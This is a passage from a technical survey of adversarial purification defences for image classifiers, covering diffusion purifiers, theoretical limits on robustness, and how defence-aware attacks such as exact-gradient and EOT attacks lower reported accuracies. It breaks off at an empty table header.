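The compression isn't equal in all directions. Suppose that along some direction the data have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$. In that case the formula implies that the purifier keeps a fraction

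$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any shift in the input. At $\sigma = 43$, a direction in which photographs vary by 100 steps keeps 84% of the shift, and one in which they vary by 10 steps keeps 5%. Yuezhang and Wei likewise found that diffusion purifiers compress perturbations that leave the set of realistic images and largely preserve those that stay on it. A purifier of this kind therefore offers little protection against an attack that changes an image in realistic ways.

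They attribute part of a diffusion purifier's measured robustness to compression and the rest to the difficulty of attacking a random system. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes even more of the robustness to randomness, and finds that these purifiers lose much of it if the attacker knows the random draws. An earlier result by Nie and colleagues (2022) also suggested that randomness matters. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under attack dropped from 71% to 40%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

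### More noise, and noise in the right places

Several later designs try to remove more of the perturbation without losing the picture. *NADD* (2026) raises the noise well above DiffPure's level and compensates by pulling the image back towards the input during the reverse process. An obvious way to do this is to guide the reverse process straight towards the input, but if the input is adversarial, this can rebuild the perturbation. NADD instead chooses a target in a ring around the input. It draws a random direction and a random distance between $\kappa_{\min}$ and $\kappa_{\max}$, and adds that shift to the input. Each reverse step then mixes the diffusion model's usual update with a move towards the target:

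$$\text{update} = (1-w)\cdot\text{diffusion step} + w\cdot\text{step towards the target}.$$

The weight $w$ shrinks as the noise falls. The target is the attacked image plus a random shift, so it still contains the perturbation. NADD switches the correction off before the final steps to avoid restoring that perturbation. NADD also injects extra noise during the reverse process. A faster type of diffusion model cuts the time per ImageNet image to 1.08 seconds, from 4.13 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware.

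NADD has a theorem that the purified image stays in the ring, but the guarantee is much weaker for the inner edge than for the outer one. With suitable weights, the image stays within $\kappa_{\max}$ of the input with a probability as high as the designer likes. The guarantee that it stays further away than $\kappa_{\min}$ applies only when $\kappa_{\min}$ is below $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi}N)$, where $N$ is the number of steps, and the guaranteed minimum probability is also $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi}N)$. For 38 steps, this value is about 0.005. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the purified image moves away from the attacked one, which is the purpose of the ring.

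Other designs vary the noise between images or within them. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level for each image from the length of its score at a reference time. This resembles the adaptive PixelDefend, which left probable images alone, and it raises a similar worry, since an attacker may be able to shape the score and so influence how much the image is purified. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that adding equal noise everywhere makes it hard to remove the perturbation while keeping the image's meaning, so it uses different amounts in different regions. *MANI-Pure* (2025) varies the noise by frequency, adding most of it to the bands that attacks disturb most.

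*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) protects part of the image rather than changing the noise. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Attacks barely change the low-frequency amplitudes, so the purifier copies them from the input during denoising. It also keeps the low-frequency phases within a set range of the input's, and the diffusion model rebuilds the rest. The method depends on attacks leaving low frequencies mostly unchanged, and an attacker who knows the defence has a reason to perturb them.

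### Training the purifier on attacks again

Li and colleagues changed the reverse process itself. A standard diffusion model learns to get from noisy clean images to clean images, and DiffPure hopes that this also works for noisy attacked images. Their model, ADBM, learns the route that purification needs. During training, the image at time $t$ is

$$x_t^{\text{bridge}} = x_t^{\text{attacked}} - k_t\, \delta,$$

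where $k_t$ is 0 at the noisy end and 1 at the clean end. The path thus starts from a noised attacked image and gradually loses the perturbation $\delta$ along with the noise. The network learns to predict the Gaussian noise plus a share of the perturbation. In use, nobody knows $\delta$, so Li and colleagues derived $k_t$ in such a way that $\delta$ drops out of the formula for the reverse step. They can start from an existing diffusion model and fine-tune it, and report an average gain of 4.4 points in robustness over DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

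*FlowPure* (2025) turns attacked images into clean ones without first adding noise. It uses flow matching, which learns a smooth deterministic path between two distributions, and it can be trained on known attacks.

Both designs use training perturbations $p(\delta)$, as PAR does and DiffPure does not, so they risk performing worse against perturbations not used in training. Their target, unlike PAR's, is the clean image.

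### Purifying features and preserving meaning

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies a vector representation of a picture instead of its pixels. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors so that the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a frog" and "a photo of a truck". CLIPure adjusts the picture's vector before this comparison, rescaling it to length one because CLIP compares only the directions of vectors.

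One version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model of CLIP vectors to make the picture's vector $v$ more probable. The other, CLIPure-Cos, needs no generative model, which makes the defence hundreds or thousands of times faster. It moves $v$ in the direction that increases its similarity to $b$, the vector of the unfinished caption "a photo of a.", and treats that similarity as a stand-in for probability.

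Zhang and colleagues justify the move by defining a purification risk, which compares the path of an attack with the path of the purifier. Their lower bound on this risk falls when the log-density is smoother at the attacked images and when clean and attacked inputs are easier to tell apart. Both conditions seem to favour CLIP's vectors over pixels. However, a smaller lower bound doesn't show that the risk itself is smaller, so the argument only motivates the move.

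A short calculation also suggests a limit on CLIPure-Cos. Steps that raise the similarity to $b$ can only mix $v$ with $b$, so the purified vector has the form $m v + n b$ before rescaling, with positive $m$. Its score for a class with caption vector $c$ is proportional to

$$m\, (v \cdot c) + n\, (b \cdot c).$$

The term $v \cdot c$ is the score before purification. The other term gives each class a bonus that depends on how much its caption resembles the unfinished caption. These bonuses have the same proportions for every picture. The method can correct an attacked picture of a frog only if they happen to favour "frog" over the wrong label. It is hard to see how that could remove attacks in general, so the method's high reported robustness needs a particularly careful test.

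*AMRM-Pure* purifies an image using the relations between its parts. It measures these with a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. The network's attention matrix records how much each patch contributes to reconstructing another. On a clean photograph, the network relies mostly on similar patches. After an attack too faint to notice, it relies more on distant, unrelated ones, and the reconstruction gets visibly worse. AMRM-Pure adjusts the input to reduce this attention shift. One of its theorems shows that the reconstruction loss on an attacked image is at least half the loss on the clean image plus a term that grows with the attention shift, up to a constant. A low loss therefore limits the shift, which is useful because the purifier doesn't have the clean image's attention matrix to compare against.

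*PurSAMERE* (2026) also relies on reconstruction error. It searches for an image whose expected error is low and stays low when the image changes slightly, on the view that stopping at a narrow dip in the error is unreliable.

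## When regions free of adversarial examples can exist

Any theorem that limits how robust a classifier can be also applies to PAR and related defences. In 2018 several groups proved such theorems, and some suggested that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. The theorems rest on assumptions about how the data are distributed across the space of possible inputs, and photographs probably violate the most important one.

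### Why a small set of errors is close to everything

The theorems use a geometric fact called concentration of measure. On the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 for $n = 500$. Nearly all points of the sphere therefore lie close to the equator, whichever axis you choose as north.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the unit sphere and all its errors sit in a cap around the north pole. On a circle, a random point is on average about a quarter of the circumference away from such a cap. In 500 dimensions, the cap must extend down to a height of 0.104 above the equator to contain 1% of the points. A typical point is then only about 0.10 away from an error, although two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap stays further from the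 rest of the sphere than any other set of the same size, so rearranging the errors can't move them further from typical points.

Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a bound for their two-sphere task. If a model has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit.

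The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. A small network whose design suited the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. When the same network was trained on only a million points, adversarial examples remained.

### Theorems for every classifier

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument well beyond spheres in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They call a space concentrated if every set with at least half the probability lies close to almost all the other points. Suppose the errors have 1% of the probability. If half the space were further than some small distance $b$ from every error, then almost every point, including some errors, would lie within $b$ of that half, which is a contradiction. So at least half the space is within $b$ of an error. Applying the property again to that half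 shows that almost every point is within $2b$ of an error.

Many standard distributions are concentrated in this sense. For example, when an input consists of $n$ independently drawn symbols, changing a number of them proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ is enough to reach an error. For 10,000 symbols, that number is some multiple of 100. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so we can conclude little about images from this case.

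A perfect classifier escapes these results too. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed that exception by counting any change from the original label as a success for the attacker. Images are points in the cube $[0,1]^n$, and the classifier divides the cube into one region per label. Take a class whose region fills at most half the cube, which is true of all classes except possibly one. The rest of the cube is then large enough that its neighbourhood covers almost everything, including most of the class's own region. Only a small "safe" volume remains. To limit how many images can fall into it, the theorem assumes that the class's density never exceeds some value $U$, where $U = 1$ means that the class is spread evenly over the cube. With an ℓ2 limit of $\varepsilon$, the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or has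 an adversarial example is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The published theorem has a misprint in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects it.

At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, the formula gives at least 85% for an evenly spread class. Once $U$ exceeds about 7, the result is negative and therefore uninformative. For the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255, it is uninformative even when $U = 1$. Shafahi and colleagues explain that this weakness is real and not a flaw in the proof. For example, if a classifier splits the cube by whether one particular pixel value is above one half, a change of 8/255 can alter the label of only about 6% of evenly spread points.

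Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption about how images arise instead of limiting their density. A generator $g$ turns a vector $z$ of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no class makes up more than half the images, then for any classifier the share of images whose label changes within a distance $\eta$ is at least

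$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. When the images are scaled to a typical length of $\sqrt{d}$, a distance of $2L$ is small if $d$ is large and the generator is smooth.

The adversarial examples in this theorem are outputs of the generator, so even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would not remove them. It would still help against other perturbations. Suppose an attacker moves a generator output $x$ by $\delta$. The output nearest to $x + \delta$ is at most $\|\delta\|$ from $x + \delta$, because $x$ is that close, and is therefore at most $2\|\delta\|$ from $x$. If the classifier assigns the same label to all outputs within a distance $r$ of $x$, the purified classifier withstands every perturbation shorter than $r/2$.

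Most robustness tests assume that the true label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. The theorems on the cube and the generator conflict with this assumption because they also apply to perfect classifiers. If the assumption holds for nearly all photographs, the true labelling is itself a robust classifier, so photographs must violate the theorems' assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with a high-dimensional $z$ cannot describe natural images.

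### Measuring concentration on real images

The results for imperfect classifiers could still matter in practice, since every trained network makes errors. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much robustness such a classifier could have on real image sets. They defined the concentration function

$$h(\mu, \alpha, \varepsilon) = \inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha\},$$

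where $\mu$ is the distribution of images, $E$ is a possible set of errors and $E_\varepsilon$ contains every point within $\varepsilon$ of $E$. A classifier with an error rate of $\alpha$ can't have a lower error rate under attack than $h$. The best possible robust accuracy at that error rate, its intrinsic robustness, is $1 - h$.

Nobody can search all possible sets $E$, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched only sets built from simple shapes. For the ℓ∞ norm, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, put a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They adjusted the boxes until the set had the required size and grew as little as possible when expanded by $\varepsilon$. For the ℓ2 norm, they built the set from balls. They proved that the minimum expanded size over such sets approaches the true minimum as the number of shapes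 and images grows.

The table compares these sets with trained classifiers, with values in percent. The ℓ∞ rows use classifiers by Mądry and colleagues, and the ℓ2 row uses one by Schott and colleagues. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Data and limit | Classifier's errors, clean | Classifier's errors, attacked | Error set, original size | Error set, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.20 | 10.70 | 1.35 | 8.28 |
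| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.00 | 20.00 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.70 | 52.96 | 14.22 | 29.21 |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the MNIST classifier was close to the estimate. On CIFAR-10, concentration could not explain a gap of almost 24 points. A better search could only find sets that grow less, so apart from sampling error the true gap was at least that large. But the estimate doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier whose errors form such a set. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that either better classifiers were possible or there was some other obstacle to finding them.

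Models have clearly had some room to improve in the seven years since. Mahloujifar and colleagues also found an error set that grew from 5.94% to 18.13% at the same limit. The best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has similar clean accuracy, and its error rate under attack is now only about 7 points above 18.13%. The comparison is rough because 18.13% is only the best result of one search.

### Classes that occupy a tiny volume

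Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a distribution $(C, \varepsilon, \delta)$-concentrated if some set $S$ contains at least $1-\delta$ of its probability but has a volume of at most $C e^{-n\varepsilon}$. This name is easily confused with concentration of measure, a different property of a space in which no large set is far from the rest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore call Pal's property "localized", a term also used in the rest of this section.

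If a classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$ under ℓ2 perturbations up to $\varepsilon$, at least one class must be localized. Some class, say frogs, must itself have a robust error of at most $\delta$. Let $A$ be the region that the classifier labels "frog", and let its core be the points in $A$ at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. A frog image withstands every attack only if the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it lies inside $A$, which means the image is in the core. The core must therefore contain at least $1-\delta$ of frog images.

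In high dimensions, the core is a tiny part of the region. Pal and colleagues scale the data to fit well inside a ball $B$ of radius 1. Adding a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside $A$, and the Brunn–Minkowski inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\text{core})^{1/n} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/n} \;\le\; \mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n}.$$

Since $B$ is at least as large as $A$, it follows that

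$$\mathrm{Vol}(\text{core}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n\, \mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-n\varepsilon}\, \mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

The constant $C$ is therefore the volume of $A$. The cube of CIFAR-10 images fits in a ball of radius 27.7, so the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 becomes 0.018 after scaling. At that limit, the core takes up at most about $5 \times 10^{-25}$ of the region's volume, yet it must contain nearly all the frog images. If the classes are equally common, every class must be localized, but the guarantee on how much of its probability lies in the small set is weaker.

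Localization alone isn't enough, because frogs and trucks could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. Each class $k$ needs its own set $S_k$ containing at least $1-\delta$ of its images, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its images may lie within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier with a robust error of at most $\delta + \gamma$. It gives label $k$ to every point within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$, except where the neighbourhoods of two classes overlap. The distance is $2\varepsilon$ because an attacker can move a frog up to $\varepsilon$ towards the trucks or a truck up to $\varepsilon$ towards the frogs, as in the earlier example of two points on a line. With $\delta = 2\%$ and $\gamma = 3\%$, the classifier would label at least 95% of images correctly even under attack.

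They also constructed data on a sphere for which the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound. One class is concentrated around a point $P$, where its density is infinite, and the other is spread evenly over the part of the sphere more than 0.1 from $P$. A hyperplane between the two classes is a good classifier. For perturbations of 0.01, it fails on 10% of the first class and almost none of the second, or about 5% overall.

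These theorems show that whether regions free of adversarial examples can exist depends on the data, but they don't settle the question for photographs. A necessary condition stated in terms of volume is easy to meet, since any thin sheet of images has almost no volume, while separation is much harder to check. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, but only for a given classifier on a finite sample. The condition can confirm that a classifier is robust on those images, but it is of little help to an operator who doesn't yet have a robust classifier.

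### Volume and resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume of real image classes. They made many copies of each photograph, altered by rotation, cropping and similar changes, and enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. For a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$, a larger $\lambda$ means stronger localization. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. It also rose with resolution in two other datasets.

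Even the lowest of these averages makes the theorem on the cube useless. With $\lambda = 0.80$ and $n = 3072$, the density must reach at least $e^{2458}$ somewhere in the box, and the bound becomes positive only at an $\varepsilon$ of about 28, half the diagonal of the cube. The boxes probably understate the true volume of a class, because each seed class had only 300 original photographs, but the margin is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion.

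In attacks on 192 networks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose. If localization were enough, robustness should not have got worse in this way. For one undefended classifier that used CLIP features to recognise seeds, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell from $1.74 \times 10^{-6}$ at 64 × 64 to $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ at 400 × 400. Adversarially trained networks also became easier to fool.

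The data probably do not force this decline. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if you enlarge digits by turning each pixel into a $b \times b$ block, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly $b$. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side makes $b$ 6.25, but the CLIP classifier's figures correspond to ℓ2 lengths of about 0.15 and 0.29, which only doubles the perturbation. A defender could shrink the large image by averaging neighbouring pixels and classify the small version, which would roughly preserve the low-resolution classifier's per-pixel robustness. The high-resolution classifier seems to lose robustness by relying on fine detail it doesn't need. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from the data and how much from network design.

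### A robust classifier can exist and be impossible to learn

Even if regions free of adversarial examples can exist for photographs, a defender has to find them from limited training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task where a perfect robust classifier exists and an accurate classifier is trivial to learn, but no method can learn a robust one from the available data.

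The first $d-1$ coordinates of each input are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. A fixed rule $\phi$ assigns a label, $+1$ or $-1$, to each pattern of these coordinates, and the last coordinate is that label times a tiny number $\delta$. A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right on clean data, but an attacker can erase this coordinate with a perturbation of size $\delta$. A robust classifier has to compute $\phi$ from the other coordinates, and $\phi$ is an arbitrary table with $2^{d-1}$ entries.

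With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses $d = 23$, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. The training set reveals at most 1.2% of them, and a learner can only guess the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy stays below 51%. A purifier can't help, because it would also need $\phi$ to restore the erased coordinate.

Their other theorem gives a number of examples that is always enough. Suppose the data lie in $[0,1]^d$ and some classifier is perfectly robust to ℓ∞ perturbations up to $\delta$. Then the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against perturbations up to $\delta/2$, given

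$$n \ge 37\,\lceil 1/\delta \rceil^{d}$$

training examples.

The proof uses the fact that images of different classes must be at least $2\delta$ apart, since otherwise the robust classifier could not exist. Suppose a test image has a training image of its own class within $\delta$. After an attack of less than $\delta/2$, that training image is still within $1.5\delta$, while every image of another class is more than $1.5\delta$ away. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label. To show that such a training image usually exists, Prach and Lampert divide the cube into $\lceil 1/\delta \rceil^d$ boxes. With 37 times as many examples as boxes, a test image falls into an empty box less than 1% of the time.

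For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\delta$ would have to be 16/255, and the formula gives a requirement of about $10^{3700}$ images. The real requirement is much lower because photographs fill so little of the cube. Prach and Lampert estimated that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions, based on how nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the dataset grows. Even so, getting neighbours within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least $10^{31}$ images.

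These numbers apply to one simple method, and other methods can need far less data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows this on the concentric spheres. A random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from other points on that sphere but only 1.64 from points on the inner one, so a nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels points on the outer sphere. A method that uses the overall structure of the distances between points gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest sample. The amount of data needed for photographs therefore depends on whether a learner can exploit their structure.

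Algorithms and model size may be obstacles as well as data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, points out that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find with available algorithms. According to results discussed in *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a model that fits its training data robustly needs far more parameters than there are training examples. Those results assume a form of concentration of measure, so they may not carry over to photographs either.

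On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that certified robustness is limited mainly by the amount of training data. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose robustness can be certified because their scores can't change by more than the input does. The networks fit the training images almost perfectly even under perturbations, so they were large enough for the available data, but they did much worse on test images. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, while longer training helped much less.

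Like the tiny last coordinate, many useful features in CIFAR-10 are evidently so faint that a small perturbation can erase them. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on this remainder still classified 85% of test images correctly. When they added back the 16 strongest directions, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35% certified accuracy, compared with 62% on complete images.

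Generated images can partly make up for the shortage of real ones. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite was trained with a million extra images from a diffusion model and reached 78.1% certified accuracy. Its developers had filtered those images with a model trained on 940 million real images, so some of the gain may come from that real data.

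## Purifiers tested by attackers who know the defence

The theory allows for a robust purifier, so only experiments can show whether a given one works. Theagarajan and colleagues described ShieldNet as "resistant to a wide variety of attacks", but nearly all of those attacks targeted only the classifier. When researchers attacked other purifiers together with their classifiers, robust accuracy usually fell sharply, in one case from about 50% to 6%.

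### Why the purifier and the classifier need a joint test

Write $T$ for the purifier. The system an attacker faces is $f(T(x))$, and by the chain rule the gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, T(x), y) = J_T(x)^\top g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image, and the matrix $J_T(x)$ describes how the purified image changes when the input changes. An attack on the classifier alone omits $J_T$.

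The omission matters because a purifier removes some changes to an image more than others. By the formula given earlier for diffusion purifiers, 43 steps of noise keep 84% of a change in a direction where photographs vary a lot, such as overall brightness, but only 5% in a direction where they vary little, such as fine texture. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 10 per unit of texture change and by 2 per unit of brightness change. An attacker who considers only the classifier changes the texture, which raises the loss after purification by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per unit. An attacker who also considers the purifier changes the brightness, which raises it by 2 × 0.84 = 1.68. Testing with only the texture attack would understate the possible rise in loss by a factor of more than three.

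Including the purifier in the gradient is often difficult. DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, so $J_T$ is a product of at least 100 matrices, and ordinary software runs out of memory because it stores the intermediate results of every step. Researchers then use an approximate gradient. If the approximation is poor, the attack fails and the measured accuracy rises, although the defence is no better.

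Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect "obfuscated gradients" in their 2018 paper. They examined nine defences from one conference that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven relied on the effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also listed warning signs of the effect. One is that a single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. Another is that accuracy does not fall to zero as the perturbation limit grows. This means the attack is at fault, because an attacker with no limit can submit a picture of something else.

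### ShieldNet's 27-hour attack

The supplement to the ShieldNet paper describes one attack on the shield and the classifier together, using single-step FGSM on 50 images. Making these images took 27 hours, compared with about one minute for the bare classifier. The supplement doesn't report how many of the images fooled ShieldNet.

Theagarajan and colleagues count the time the attack takes in the defence's favour. This has some merit, because one step took about 32 minutes per image. A 20-step attack on the same 50 images would have taken more than three weeks, and many attackers would give up. But Athalye and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that a slower attack does not mean a more robust classifier. Worst-case robustness depends on whether a damaging perturbation exists. The time needed to find it also depends on the attacker's method and hardware, both of which improve.

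In the 2021 follow-up, a PGD attack took 14 hours to succeed 50 times. This shows that an attacker who knows ShieldNet can beat it, but robust accuracy can't be calculated from that time alone.

### PixelDefend and the identity shortcut

According to Athalye and colleagues, PixelDefend's designers had similarly dismissed an attack through the whole system because the purifier, written out as one network, is extremely deep, and its gradients are unstable and take a lot of computation.

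Athalye and colleagues avoided computing the difficult gradient. Their attack runs the real purifier on the image, but calculates which way to change the input as if the purifier had returned it untouched. In the formula above, this replaces $J_T$ with the identity matrix. The approximation is reasonable for PixelDefend because its output stays within 16 steps of its input. This attack cut PixelDefend's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 46% to 9%. Placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

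No one appears to have published ShieldNet's robust accuracy under a defence-aware attack. PixelDefend's 9% is the closest comparison, since both purifiers use a PixelCNN. ShieldNet's random draws and its training on the classifier's loss might make it more robust, although an attacker can average over the draws.

The identity shortcut has since also caused false confidence. *NADD* lists CIFAR-10 accuracies under attacks of this type of 9% for PixelDefend, 81.45% for DiffPure and 85.24% for NADD. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests that the higher figures reflect a weaker attack rather than better defences. The shortcut works well on simple filters and JPEG compression because their output is close to their input. Diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images, so computing gradients as if they did nothing misleads the attacker.

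Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured how misleading the identity shortcut is. Their program computes the exact gradient by storing only the image and the random noise at each purification step, then recomputing everything else as it works backwards. Memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes, but computing time roughly doubles. On the same CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy against attacks using the identity shortcut and 41.76% against attacks using the exact gradient.

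The largest correction was to a purifier built on an energy-based model, which moves the image towards lower energy, and so higher density, in 1,500 small random steps. Ordinary software ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps. The purifier's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 54.90% using the shortcut. Du and colleagues trained a version with a smoother network so that exact gradients would be well behaved. Its robust accuracy was 49.80% under the shortcut, close to the original claim, but 6.08% under the exact gradient, so nearly all of its apparent robustness came from the length of the computation.

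### What randomness does to a test

A random purifier returns a different image each time, so the gradient from a single run is partly noise. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs. Averaging 20 runs, as most recent tests do, cuts the noise by a factor of about 4.5. If an attack skips the averaging, a random purifier can look robust only because the attack keeps changing direction.

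A purifier's robust accuracy under a given attack also depends on how its runs are scored. Suppose the system labels an attacked image correctly on 70% of its runs. If it answers once, the attacker fails 70% of the time. If it takes a vote over many runs, the attacker almost always fails. But if the attacker can submit the same image ten times and needs only one wrong answer, the probability that the system answers correctly all ten times is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%.

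In *DiffBreak* (released in 2024, published in 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argued that earlier tests of diffusion purifiers used incorrect gradients and based their scores on a single random purification, which ignores the risk of repeated submissions. They also argued that gradient attacks on these systems mainly steer the diffusion model, so that the purifier itself produces images the classifier gets wrong. Correcting both faults in the tests removed most of the purifiers' apparent robustness.

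They proposed taking a majority vote over several purified copies as a fairer way to use such a defence. The vote recovered part of the robustness, but another attack, which spread its changes more systematically over the image, defeated the purifiers even with voting. That attack limits changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ norm, so its results are not directly comparable with those for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

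Du and colleagues likewise found that averaging 50 purifications only sometimes helps. It raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 88.82% to 93.33%. Robust accuracy rose from 70.00% to 77.65% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, but fell slightly, from 43.53% to 41.76%, under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. These mixed results are consistent with the earlier calculation for ShieldNet's ten draws.

Purifying each image only once also makes results hard to reproduce. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image, and between 55.0% and 58.3% with 50.

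Randomness in a purifier can make an attack, as well as a defence, look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack*, a 2023 attack on diffusion purifiers, reduced DiffPure's reported accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran it, scored each image over 50 purifications, and got 61.57%. They attribute the difference to stopping at the first random run that gives a wrong label and counting it as a success. This overstates the attack if each image gets one answer, but it is close to the right measure if an attacker can keep resubmitting the image.

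### DiffPure's accuracy since 2022

DiffPure has been re-evaluated the most thoroughly. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the adjoint method to approximate the gradient with less memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks developed for ordinary classifiers were suitable for purifiers. They replaced the adjoint method with exact gradients through a shortened purifier that takes fewer, longer steps, and found much lower accuracy.

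The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy in percent with the same type of classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 (a wider ResNet). APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Test | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack | 63.06 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with EOT | 46.84 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | APGD with EOT | 42.75 |
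| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD with EOT | 41.76 |

Most of the fall had happened by 2023. The 2026 tests used 510 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so the last three rows differ only modestly. Two attacks with exact gradients gave results within a point of each other, which is some evidence that the figure is roughly accurate, though a better attack could still lower it.

DiffPure with an ordinary classifier keeps 42% accuracy under attack, slightly below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept in 2017. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ. DiffPure's advantages are that it doesn't require retraining the classifier and loses little accuracy on clean inputs.

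The result also depends on the diffusion model's training data. Du and colleagues tested an older type of diffusion purifier. It was 35.48% accurate under attack when trained on CIFAR-10 itself, 37.89% when trained on CINIC-10 (a mix of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures), and 7.65% when trained on pictures of food. The version trained on food still had 82.75% accuracy on clean images, so an operator who checked only clean images would miss most of the problem.

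### Current figures

*NADD* is among the strongest purifiers with 2026 results. Its diffusion model needs fewer than 40 steps, few enough for the attacker to use exact gradients. The next table compares its accuracies, in percent, with DiffPure's. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. NADD's accuracies under attack come from samples of 512 images, and its clean accuracies come from full test sets.

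| Purifier | Data and classifier | Attack | Clean | Attacked | Images attacked |
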